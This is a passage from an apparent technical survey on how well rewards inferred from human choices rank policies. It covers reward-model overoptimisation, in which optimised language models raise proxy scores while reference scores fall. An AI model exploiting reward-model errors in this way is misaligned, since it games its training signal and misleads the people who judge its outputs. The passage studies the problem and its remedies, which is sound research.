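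| Home to the junction for B and C | 12 | 0 | −12 | −18 | 1 |

Someone who compares sums would choose the junction 99 per cent of the time under the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula. Someone who compares regrets would choose the bridge 73 per cent of the time. If the analyst reads that 73 per cent as a comparison of sums, with a minute of driving fixed at −1, the bridge stretch must score 1 higher:

(−8 − 3w) − (−12) = 1

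This gives w = 1, so the analyst concludes that C is three minutes better than B. The commuter chose the bridge because it leads to a better route, but the analyst wrongly took this to mean that the commuter doesn't much mind tolls. Asking about complete routes would have avoided the error.

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The task was to drive a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid, gaining 50 dollars for reaching the destination and losing 50 for hitting a sheep, with small costs and gains along the way. Participants learned the rules and payoffs from instructions and practice games, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

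Regret predicted these preferences better than summed reward did, and the rewards learned using regret tended to lead to better policies. The researchers had even collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the summed-reward model. Without that batch, the model produced policies worse than acting at random.

Because the participants had learned the payoffs, Knox and colleagues could check the models against a known reward, which most studies of human preferences can't do. But each move in the game always had the same result. Regret then depends only on the rewards in the segment and the change in prospects between its start and its end, so we can't tell from the study whether people judge the quality of a decision or just look at where the van ended up. The distinction matters when results depend on chance. A clear day and a jammed day on R follow from the same choice, so they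 have equal regret in the version that Knox and colleagues use for random transitions, even though the trip is 40 minutes shorter on the clear day.

They also prove that unlimited preferences based on regret are enough to identify the optimal policies, even without noise, while preferences based on summed reward may not be. For instance, adding a constant to every step's reward can change the best route, but it doesn't change how the sums compare for segments of equal length. If people compare sums, comparisons of single steps, which developers commonly use to train language models, also can't be used to infer the discount factor.

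Noisy regret preferences are especially useful for ranking policies. The regret of a single move is the same quantity as its penalty in Zhao and colleagues' recipe, and those penalties determine the gap between any two policies in that environment. This works only if people can recognise good decisions, which is doubtful in an unfamiliar city.

### How wrong can the model be?

Skalse and Abate derive exact conditions for how far a person's behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward is wrong. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, summarise an earlier version of that work as showing that a wrong model almost always produces a wrong reward. But with enough data, the noisily rational model still leads to the right optimal policies if the real person takes optimal actions more often than any others.

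Under limited consideration, the analyst can identify the best route and still rank the others wrongly. When the commuter considers C on 40 per cent of days, the analyst correctly ranks A first because it is both the best route and the one taken most often, but puts B and C in the wrong order. For a single choice, the analyst gets the whole order right only if the commuter takes the better of any two routes more often. Even this condition doesn't determine the sizes of the reward gaps between routes, which matter for comparing mixed policies.

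Conditions like these separate harmless mistakes from harmful ones, but they don't show whether a small mistake does little harm. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, find that it can do a lot of harm. They measure the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and those the model assumes. They prove that, when actions are continuous, this divergence can be arbitrarily small while the squared error in the inferred reward's parameters exceeds half its largest possible value.

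The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the actions in the dataset. For example, the commuter might be able to leave home at any instant between seven and eight, and the analyst has recorded one departure. A model could be right about the whole hour except for a tiny fraction of a second around that departure, when people with one particular reward are far more likely to leave than the model assumes. This error hardly affects the overall probabilities, but it completely changes what the analyst should infer from the recorded departure. Hong and colleagues regard such a case as contrived, because the error has to fall exactly where the data are.

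They also give conditions under which the damage stays in proportion:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

The average on the right covers the states that the person visits under the true reward. The constant c measures how sharply the likelihood of the person's choices peaks as the reward parameters vary. The main condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that if raising a parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues admit that some simple navigation problems violate this condition. They also assume that unlimited data would identify the reward uniquely.

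The constant 2/c can be large, as it is for the commuter's routes. If C comes to mind on 40 per cent of days, the true weights are about 0.26 per minute and 0.44 per euro. With those weights, a model that assumes full consideration predicts frequencies of 58, 17 and 25 per cent, a divergence of only 0.07 from the real 70, 20 and 10. But fitting that model gives weights of 0.92 and 2.64, with a squared error of 5.3, and reverses the order of B and C. This is consistent with the theorem because the faster routes also cost more, so the choices barely separate the two weights. As a result, c is at most about 0.02 and 2/c is at least 100.

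Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging. In three grid worlds, a simulated person could stop at a nearby waypoint or take a dangerous path to a more valuable goal. Some underestimated the chance of slipping, which made them too keen on the goal, and others were short-sighted, which made them too keen on the waypoint. In both cases, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred value of the goal.

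Hong and colleagues then asked ten people to play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and trained a program to imitate their combined play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the assumed model of the players step by step from near-optimal play towards the imitated play, the estimate of the pad's position improved.

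This test favours the method because the reward had only one unknown number and each step moved the model directly towards the truth. Someone improving a model of real commuters might account for the routes people forget but not for their false beliefs. If the two errors had partly cancelled each other out, correcting only one could make the ranking worse.

### The same behaviour with the opposite reward

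All the models so far assume that the commuter is at least trying to do well. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what can be inferred from behaviour without that assumption. They call a mapping from rewards to policies a planner, and they look for pairs of a planner and a reward that produce the observed behaviour. Any reward can belong to such a pair, because the planner might ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy.

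A planner can also be anti-rational. Take any planner and reward that explain what someone does. Reverse the sign of the reward, and replace the planner with one that reverses the sign again before it plans. The behaviour is identical, but every comparison changes direction. For the commuter's frequencies, the possible readings include these:

| Assumption about the commuter | A minus B | B minus C | Order |
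|---|---|---|---|
| Takes better routes more often, considers all three | 1.25 | 0.69 | A, B, C |
| Takes better routes more often, considers C on 40% of days | 1.25 | −0.41 | A, C, B |
| Takes worse routes more often, considers all three | −1.25 | −0.69 | C, B, A |
| Drives out of habit, whatever the reward | Unknown | Unknown | Any |

When the model of the person's behaviour is correct, observing the person in new environments often reduces the remaining ambiguity. It may not help here, because the anti-rational commuter would react to a closed road exactly as the rational one would. Armstrong and Mindermann add that for any policy a machine adopts on the person's behalf, some reward makes its regret at least half the largest possible regret.

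Assuming that the commuter is anti-rational makes the explanation only slightly more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Reversing two signs adds only a few symbols to that program, so a preference for short programs barely distinguishes a sensible reward from its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also show that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that ignores it. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and uses a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward. Any successful explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these contain almost nothing else. A believable explanation needs more information, such as how strongly each bias affects each kind of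 choice. They argue, but don't prove, that it will therefore be longer than the absurd ones.

These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest program, so the claims cover only "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short. That restriction seems mild. The sign reversal, which reverses every comparison, doesn't depend on the unproved part of the argument.

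### Assumptions that restore the ranking

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and these judgements often agree. People must therefore share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which rewards are likely. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and observation alone can't supply them.

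An analyst can rule out the last two rows of the table by assuming only that commuters take better routes more often when they consider all of them, which hardly anyone would dispute. Choosing between the first two rows requires knowing whether the commuter thinks of C, a factual question that the analyst can investigate. The hardest cases are those like the monthly toll bill, where someone has to decide whether the commuter undervalues later costs by mistake or really cares less about them.

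Asking the commuter would help, but Armstrong and Mindermann warn against treating the answer as final. In one study they cite, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. That is a good reason to distrust fine distinctions between B and C, but much less reason to doubt someone who says they dislike traffic jams.

Another approach is to use data from people whose rewards are known to learn how behaviour relates to rewards. Supervised Reward Inference, the method of Schwarzer and colleagues, trains a neural network on many tasks, each with examples of behaviour and a set of states labelled with their rewards. Given new behaviour, the network predicts the reward of any state without an explicit model of the person. With enough data and a flexible enough network, its prediction approaches the posterior mean of the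 reward, which is enough to rank policies by their mean expected return.

Schwarzer and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot arms. In one test, the arm had to pick up an object and place it somewhere, but the demonstrations only showed it reaching towards the goal. On a scale from 0 (no closer to the goal) to 1 (goal reached), policies trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true reward and zero or less for ordinary imitation methods. In a simpler task, some demonstrators always reached for a position systematically displaced from the goal, in the extreme case its mirror image. The method worked well despite these errors because they were consistent, so the network could learn to undo them. Similarly, examples with known rewards would reveal that the sign was reversed for an anti-rational commuter.

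The training examples must come from the same kind of behaviour as the new ones. An analyst could pay volunteers a fixed amount for each minute saved, minus their tolls, and learn how their choices relate to that reward. To apply the result to the commuter, the analyst must make two assumptions that the experiment's data can't confirm: that people treat an experimenter's money as they treat their own time and tolls, and that the volunteers forget routes about as often as the commuter does.

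The method also needs a lot of labelled data. In a harder version of the pick-and-place task, the score was 0.78 with 1,280 tasks and 10,000 labelled states per task, but only 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 states each. Most failures came from gaps in the labelled states. When the labels didn't cover states that a policy might visit, the network sometimes wrongly gave those states high rewards, and the policies trained on those rewards steered towards them.

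## Comparisons in a new environment or after training on the reward

A correct ranking can become wrong in two ways. The environment can change, so the same policy produces different trajectories. Or someone can use the inferred reward to choose or train a policy, which favours policies whose scores are too high. Both problems can arise even when the behavioural model is exactly right.

### Loading the coin

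In the earlier example, a person can bet on a fair coin or stay out for a reward of 0.5. A reward that assigns 1 to heads and −1 to tails gives every policy the same expected return as a reward that assigns 0 to both. If the coin is instead loaded to land heads 90 per cent of the time, betting is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 under the first reward, which is better than staying out, but it is still worth 0 under the second, which is worse.

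Skalse and colleagues prove a much more general result. For any action whose transition probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one, and for any number, some reward is indistinguishable from the true one in the old environment and gives the action exactly that average reward in the new one. For the coin, such a reward gives x for heads and −x for tails. It averages zero with the fair coin and 0.8x with the loaded one, so the average reward for betting on the loaded coin is 4 if x is 5 and −4 if x is −5. The result holds for any number of demonstrations, but it relies on rewards that can depend on the next state.

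The theorem holds however small the change is, because it puts no limit on the reward. If the coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, betting beats staying only if x is above 25. An analyst who can rule out such large rewards can still settle some comparisons. The interval that Lazzati and Metelli use to compare two policies carries over, with visitation distributions from the new environment. If p is the probability of heads, betting beats staying by

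(2p − 1)x − 0.5

If p is 0.9 and x is between −1 and 1, this lies between −1.3 and 0.3, so staying could be better or worse. If p is between 0.25 and 0.75, it is never above zero, so staying is certainly at least as good.

Some changes to the environment don't affect how policies compare. If the council closes route A, the policies that never use A still produce the same trajectories, provided the traffic on the other roads doesn't change, so their order stays the same.

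### Rewards that depend only on the state

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) attributes many failures in new environments to potential shaping. Shaping is harmless in any environment if it depends on the state the person actually reaches. But many algorithms infer a reward for each state and action, and the shaping in that reward can do harm when the action no longer leads to the same state as before.

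Suppose again that the commuter values a euro at two minutes and that the inferred reward includes a potential of 5 at the bridge on route A. Roadworks beyond the toll booth now divert drivers from the bridge to the junction where B and C separate. The first stretch still reduces the commuter's reward by 14, and C is the best route from the junction.

| Route after the diversion | True return | Return under the shaped reward |
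|---|---|---|
| Start on A, then C from the junction | −31 | −26 |
| C all the way | −29 | −29 |

The shaped reward still adds 5 for the turn towards the bridge. Before the roadworks, the commuter lost those 5 on leaving the bridge, but the diverted drivers never reach it. The shaped reward therefore ranks the diverted route first, although that route is worse by 2.

Fu and colleagues avoid this with a reward that depends only on the current state. Their method, adversarial IRL, trains a policy to imitate an expert and a classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier's estimate of the probability that a move came from the expert is

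e^f / (e^f + π(a | s)), where f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here π(a | s) is the imitating policy's probability of the action, g is the inferred reward, and h accounts for the shaping. If f were not split into g and h, it would become the logarithm of the expert's action probability. That logarithm ranks policies correctly in the original environment, but after the environment changes, it can reward a policy just for copying the expert's old actions.

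Their main theorem assumes that the true reward depends only on the state and that all states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Under these assumptions, the inferred reward equals the true reward plus a constant. This is because a state-only reward can't vary with the action, so the potential must be the same at every state that the person could reach next. Since all states are linked, the potential is the same at all of them.

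This reasoning is sound when each action has only one possible result. The theorem is also meant to cover random transitions, but a version of the coin game is a counterexample. Suppose the reward is 1 in the state "heads", −1 in "tails", 0.5 in "stayed" and 0 at the start, where the person chooses. After each result, the game moves to one of these four states at random, so all four are linked. Changing the reward to 0 in both "heads" and "tails" leads to the same behaviour with a fair coin but not with a loaded one. The potential only has to have the same average after each action, not the same value in every possible next state.

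The method can still work when actions have random outcomes. Fu and colleagues tested it on random environments with 16 states and four actions, and the state-only version recovered the true reward. This is probably because, in each state, four actions with different transition probabilities impose three conditions on the potential. Across all states, that makes 48 conditions on 16 unknown values, which normally leaves only a constant undetermined. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes the state-only reward as identified up to a constant. Adding a constant to the reward can still change the ranking of policies if some trajectories end sooner than others.

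Two tests measured only planning with inferred rewards after the environment changed. In one, the researchers moved the wall of a maze after training, and only the state-only version of adversarial IRL consistently led to policies that reached the goal. In the other, they disabled and shrank two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run, then trained a new policy on the inferred reward. The new policy scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward and −58.8 for copying the old policy.

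Whether a state-only reward is suitable depends on what the person cares about. Travel times and tolls depend on the road segment, which is a state, but a dislike of hard left turns is about actions. In a simulated running task where the environment did not change, the state-only version scored 891.9, compared with 1,839.8 for the version that could also use actions.

### Learning from several environments

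Watching the person in more than one environment can reduce the ambiguity without restricting the form of the reward. If the person is noisily rational and the reward depends on the state and action, behaviour in one environment determines the reward only up to shaping, and the possible shaping depends on that environment's transition probabilities. A second environment can rule out rewards that don't fit the behaviour in both. With S states, shaping has S free values in each environment, one of which is a constant that no environment can rule out. Two environments leave only this constant undetermined if a matrix combining their transition probabilities has rank 2S − 1.

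*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that this rank condition isn't enough when the analyst has a limited number of demonstrations. In its example, an expert gets a reward of 1 in one of two states. In the first environment, the expert's actions don't affect the next state, so the behaviour is the same whether the reward is 1 or −1. In the second, one action has a tiny effect. The two environments together satisfy the rank condition, but the sign-reversed reward still fits the behaviour in both almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions matter, a planner using the reversed reward does very badly.

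The paper therefore replaces the yes-or-no condition with angles that measure how much two environments differ in the shaping they allow. When the angle is smaller, the analyst has to fit the behaviour more accurately. The paper also proves that a reward inferred in a single environment can be used for planning after a small enough change to the transition probabilities.

Villin and colleagues' method chooses the environments in which to request demonstrations. They measure success by the largest loss from planning with the inferred reward over a list of environments. Once the first estimate is reliable, the bound on this loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rounds, however many environments are available. In the experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. For their theory, they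 assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the analyst knows how consistent the expert is. Some error may remain in environments outside the list, no matter how many demonstrations the analyst collects.

This loss is more informative about rankings than ordinary planning loss. Because the expert's choices are noisy, a loss of exactly zero in an environment means that the inferred reward reproduces all the expert's action probabilities in every state the expert can reach. The inferred reward then also gives the right gap between any two policies in that environment. A small but positive loss guarantees less, especially for policies that rely on actions the expert rarely takes.

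### What data from the old environment can support

Zhao and colleagues extend their sample bounds to new environments. For each state and action, they divide how often a policy takes that action in that state in the new environment by how often the pair appears in the old data. The coefficient C is the largest of these ratios. In the bound on the number of recorded trips, the earlier coverage coefficient κ is replaced by A × C, where A is the number of actions. The data must still cover both policies in a comparison.

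This bound concerns estimation error and doesn't show which of the feasible rewards is the target. That choice now matters more. In the original environment, the V terms in the recipe cancel, and only the penalties affect the ranking. In a new environment, the expected return becomes

J(π; r) = V_1(s_1) − Σ d × penalty + Σ d × (E_new[V] − E_old[V])

where d is the visitation distribution of π in the new environment, and the two averages are of the next state's V under the new and old transition probabilities.

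The free road R is clear on half of all days. Suppose better traffic lights make it clear on nine days in ten. If V is −10 on a clear day and −50 on a jammed one, R's average rises from −30 to −14, which is above route A's −26. If V is −28 and −32, the average rises only to −28.4, and A stays ahead. The commuter's behaviour before the change fits both rewards equally well. An analyst who assumes that only minutes and euros matter can rule out the second reward, because it barely distinguishes a 10-minute drive from a 50-minute one. The prediction that the commuter will switch to R therefore depends on that assumption.

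### Why the winner's score is too high

A ranking can fail even if the environment stays the same. Suppose an analyst scores 100 equally good policies, and the errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest score is about 2.5 too high on average, because the policies are equally good and the top score is therefore the one with the largest positive error.

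| Number of equally good policies | Average error in the highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

This selection effect also means the error bars need to be wider. A range of ±2 covers the error of one policy chosen in advance about 95 per cent of the time. To cover the errors of all 100 policies at once with the same probability, the range has to be about ±3.5.

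Choosing the policy with the highest score can still be worthwhile. If true quality and scoring error are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the winner of 100 policies scores about 3.5 of those standard deviations above the average policy, and on average half of that lead is real. Scoring the winner again with an independent estimate gives the right value on average, because the new errors did not affect the choice. A second estimate based on the same data may repeat the first one's errors.

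### Errors on rare behaviour

The selection effect is worse when some scores are much less accurate than others. Suppose 990 of 1,000 policies behave in ways that the data cover well. Their true quality averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other ten do something unusual, and each has a true quality of −2, but the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 5.

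If all the errors are normal and independent, the reward orders about 96 per cent of random pairs correctly. Yet one of the ten bad policies has the highest score about four times in five, because their large errors make extreme scores more likely. The bad policies are so rare that they hardly affect the average accuracy.

An inferred reward tends to have this pattern of errors because the analyst has little evidence about rare behaviour. A simple bound shows how training on the reward makes this worse:

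error in a policy's score ≤ largest ratio × average error in the data

Like the coefficient C, the ratio compares the policy's actions with those in the data. If an action makes up 1 per cent of the data and the new policy always takes it, the ratio is 100. An average error of 0.05 on the data could then become an error of 5 in the policy's score. Training makes the policy take actions with high inferred rewards more often, including actions whose inferred rewards are high only because of errors.

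*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a low enough average error in the reward guarantees low regret for a policy trained on it. But for any fixed level of error, some data distributions allow a reward to meet that level and still lead to a policy with high regret. Similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. Low average error is therefore reassuring only if the analyst also knows how well the data cover the policies that training could produce.

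### Language-model scores across prompts

Reward models for language models have another limit, even with perfect data. Developers usually show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better.

Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula, the probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt doesn't change that probability. Each prompt can have a different constant. The preferences therefore determine the difference in score between two answers to the same prompt, but not between answers to different prompts. Skalse and colleagues' result for noisy preferences leaves only one shared constant undetermined because it also allows comparisons between trajectories that start in different states. Here each prompt is a separate starting state, and nobody compares answers to different prompts.

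Averages over a shared set of prompts can still rank policies. If two language models each answer the same cooking prompt and the same legal prompt, adding 10 to every score for the legal prompt raises both averages by 5 and leaves the models' ranking unchanged.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lead of model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking prompt | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Legal prompt | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
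| Legal prompt plus 10 | 9 | 11 | 2 |
| New average | 6 | 6.5 | 0.5 |

The constant cancels because both models answer the same prompts equally often. It doesn't cancel if 80 per cent of model 1's prompts are about cooking and 80 per cent of model 2's are about law. In that case, model 1 leads by 1 with the original scores, but model 2 leads by 5 after the developer adds the constant.

A real reward model gives every answer a definite score, but the constant in each prompt's scores comes from the model's design and training rather than from the preferences. Hiding every answer that scores below zero would therefore be arbitrary. Keeping the highest-scoring answers from a mix of prompts would also be arbitrary, because it would favour prompts with large constants.

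Averages over shared prompts still depend on the scale of the scores, and score gaps are larger when people choose more consistently, as with the more consistent commuter. If people are four times as consistent about legal answers as about cooking, the gap of 2 on the legal prompt is equivalent to only 0.5 on the cooking scale. Model 1 would then be ahead by 0.25 on average.

The constants don't affect ordinary training. Developers often reward a model for high scores and penalise it for moving away from its original behaviour. The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

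original probability × e^(r(x, y) / β)

where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A constant for the prompt multiplies this expression by the same factor for every answer, so the probabilities stay the same. Errors in the gaps between answers do affect training.

### When training continues too long

The best-known measurements of this problem date from 2022 and 2023 and used much smaller language models than today's. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the large model's choices, then optimised a language model against each proxy. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

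As optimisation continued, the proxy scores kept rising, but the reference scores rose and then fell. A proxy could therefore correctly rank an early version of the language model above the original, but wrongly rank a later version above the early one. Larger proxies and more preference data generally gave better results.

They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised and original policies. For best-of-n sampling, the improvement in the reference score followed the curve

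d × (α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy, and this β is unrelated to the training penalty. The improvement peaks at d = α / 2β and has disappeared at twice that distance. The divergence for best-of-n is about ln n − (n − 1) / n, so d is about 1.9 with 100 answers and 2.4 with 1,000. Each further increase in d therefore takes many more answers.

The reference was itself a reward model, so the experiment shows how far a proxy departs from the model that produced its training data, not from human judgement. Using a model as the reference let the researchers score as many answers as they liked, but the curve wouldn't show any errors in the reference that people would notice.

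In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models that differed only in their random starting points. The models performed similarly on data like their training data, but they gave very different scores to answers from language models optimised against one of them. Their preference accuracy had not shown which of their disagreements would matter after a language model was trained on the reward.

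Combining several reward models reduced the problem, particularly when the models already differed at the start of pretraining (learning from general text) rather than only in the later training on preferences. Some failures remained because all the combined models made similar mistakes. Agreement between reward models is therefore weak evidence about a new kind of answer if none of them learned from preferences about similar answers.

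A more direct remedy is to collect new preferences about the trained model's own answers, like the two extra game rankings for the Breakout policies. These preferences better cover the behaviour that training has made common. Further training changes the model's behaviour again, so comparisons with the next version also need new evidence.

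## Testing whether an inferred reward ranks correctly

A planner chooses route A under both of the commuter's candidate rewards, one of which counts a euro as two minutes and the other as three, so a test that checks only the planner's route can't distinguish them. A test of the ranking must include options other than the best one and compare their order with a reference, such as a known reward, known scores, people's judgements or results in the world.

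### What a trained policy can show

The usual test starts from an environment in which the researchers know the true reward. They train a policy on the inferred reward and measure the policy's return under the true one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method and describes two ways it can mislead. Training can fail, so the policy scores poorly even though the inferred reward is right. A policy trained on a bad reward can also score well, because a wrong order among the lesser options does no harm until the best one becomes unavailable.

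Adversarial IRL produces an imitating policy along with its reward, and testing that policy instead of one newly trained on the reward can also mislead researchers. In a maze task, Gleave and colleagues found that two such imitating policies had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. But policies trained from scratch on the two inferred rewards had returns of −27.3 and −30.7.

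### Measuring the distance between two rewards with EPIC

If the true reward is known, researchers can compare the inferred reward with it directly and train nothing. Simple subtraction won't do, because scaling and potential shaping change the numbers in a reward without changing how it ranks policies. Gleave and colleagues' Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) removes both:

1. Adjust the reward for each move from state s to state s′ by action a to cancel any shaping. The adjusted reward is r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)], where the capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions.
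2. Sample moves from a chosen distribution, called the coverage distribution, and calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards. Rescaling a reward doesn't affect the correlation.
3. Convert the correlation into a distance, √((1 − ρ) / 2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

The first step works because shaping changes all the rewards for leaving a state by the same potential. Their average changes by the same amount, so subtracting it cancels the potential.

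Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance D limits the loss from planning with the wrong reward:

loss ≤ 16 × K × ‖r‖ × D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖r‖ is the size of the true reward, and K is large if the coverage distribution rarely contains the moves that the optimal policies make. With ten states, three actions and uniform coverage, K can be as high as 300. If γ is 0.9 and ‖r‖ is 1, the bound is then 48,000 × D. But when all rewards lie between −1 and 1, no two returns can differ by more than 20, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.0004. It also covers only the two optimal policies, so it doesn't test the order of B and C.

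The distances were more informative in practice than the bound suggests. The table shows results from the maze, where the coverage distribution consists of moves by a policy that acts at random. The last column is for the maze with the wall moved.

| Reward used for training | EPIC distance from true reward | True return, original maze | True return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
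| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, state only | 0.572 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, state and action | 0.776 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance predicts the returns of the learned rewards in both mazes. The poor result for the state-only reward contrasts with Fu and colleagues' success in their own maze experiment. Gleave and colleagues designed the last reward, Mirage, to make the test fail. It matches the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal. Random moves seldom reach that spot, so the distance is tiny, but a trained policy goes there. When half the coverage came from an expert that could get around the wall and half from random moves, the distance rose to 0.397. An evaluator who doesn't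 know where a reward is wrong can't be sure the coverage includes those places.

### Moves that can't happen

EPIC pairs up states at random, so it scores physically impossible moves, such as a robot teleporting across a room. This is deliberate, because a move that is impossible in one environment might be possible in another. But a learned reward has never been fitted to such moves, so its values for them are arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can make the comparison unreliable. The paper proposes the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which follows the same steps as EPIC but draws the next states from a model of the environment, so nearly all the moves it scores are realistic.

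They tested both distances on a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target.

| Reward used for training | DARD | EPIC | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Correct for possible moves, random for the rest | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

EPIC rates the reward learned from preferences as closer to the truth than the one learned from labels, although the reward learned from preferences led to a much worse policy. DARD ranks the two correctly, but the difference between 0.050 and 0.064 does not show that the return will fall by more than half. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works badly when neighbouring moves have nearly the same reward, as in robot tasks with very short time steps, because small errors in the reward then dominate the comparison. They did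 not prove a bound on the loss.

### A distance that covers every pair of policies

Neither distance removes S′-redistribution, the change that moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping its average the same. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, remove that too. STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances. One version replaces each reward with

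E[r(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where V is the expected return from each state under some fixed policy, such as acting at random, and the average is over the next states that the action can lead to. It then divides the result by its length, which removes the scale, and measures the distance between the two standardised rewards. The result is zero exactly when both rewards put all policies in the same order.

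For the commuter's single choice at home, standardising a reward means subtracting the three routes' average return from each route's return, then dividing the resulting vector by its length. Suppose a euro is worth two minutes, so the true returns of A, B and C are −26, −30 and −29. The table compares three estimates with these true returns. The last column gives the most one could lose by trusting the estimate when choosing between two policies, including policies that mix routes.

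| Estimated returns of A, B and C | Estimated order | Distance from truth (0 to 2) | Largest loss in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −52, −60, −58 | A, C, B | 0 | 0 |
| −29, −30, −31 | A, B, C | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| −26, −30, −26.1 | A, C, B | 0.76 | 2.9 |

The second estimate puts B and C in the wrong order. Its largest loss comes from rating B equal to a coin toss between A and C, although the coin toss is 2.5 minutes better. The third estimate orders all three routes correctly but is slightly further from the true reward. It rates C equal to a policy that takes A on 39 days out of 40 and B on the other, although C is 2.9 minutes worse. A STARC distance therefore measures how well a reward ranks policies in general, but doesn't show whether a particular pair is in the right order.

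Skalse and colleagues prove that in any given environment there is a constant U such that

loss ≤ U × range × distance

for any two policies that the inferred reward puts in the wrong order or ties. The range is the gap between the best and worst expected returns under the true reward, which is 4 for the commuter. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, so a large distance guarantees that the inferred reward misjudges some pair of policies badly. Apart from constant factors, any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC.

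EPIC has neither guarantee. Skalse and colleagues extend its upper bound to all pairs of policies, but that bound depends on the size of the reward, which can be huge even when the range is small. Suppose that in the coin game heads pays 1,000 and tails −1,000 under both rewards, while staying out pays 0.5 under one and −0.5 under the other. The large payoffs make the two rewards almost perfectly correlated, so their EPIC distance is close to zero. But with a fair coin the large payoffs cancel on average, so the two rewards rank staying out and betting in opposite orders, and STARC gives them the largest possible distance.

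STARC's guarantee holds only in the environment used to calculate the distance, and it doesn't extend to individual trajectories. The two rewards in the earlier fair-coin example have a STARC distance of zero but rank the trajectories differently. Another way to compare trajectories is to correlate their returns under the two rewards, which Gleave and colleagues used as a baseline. This works if all the trajectories start in the same state. Otherwise, shaping the starting states can push the resulting distance anywhere between 0 and 1.

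Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC. These losses, like the returns in the two earlier experiments, came from optimal or trained policies. The support for STARC as a test of ranking therefore comes more from its theorems than from its experiments.

Another difficulty is that researchers have to estimate the distance from samples in large environments. On a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated that the true reward was 0.90 from a shaped copy and 1.71 from a copy with its sign reversed, when the correct distances were 0 and 2. Noise weakens the correlation between the standardised rewards, which probably explains why both estimates moved towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards. The order of the distances was still correct,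 so researchers could use the estimates to pick the best of several inferred rewards, but not to judge whether it was good enough.

### Comparing predicted returns with true returns

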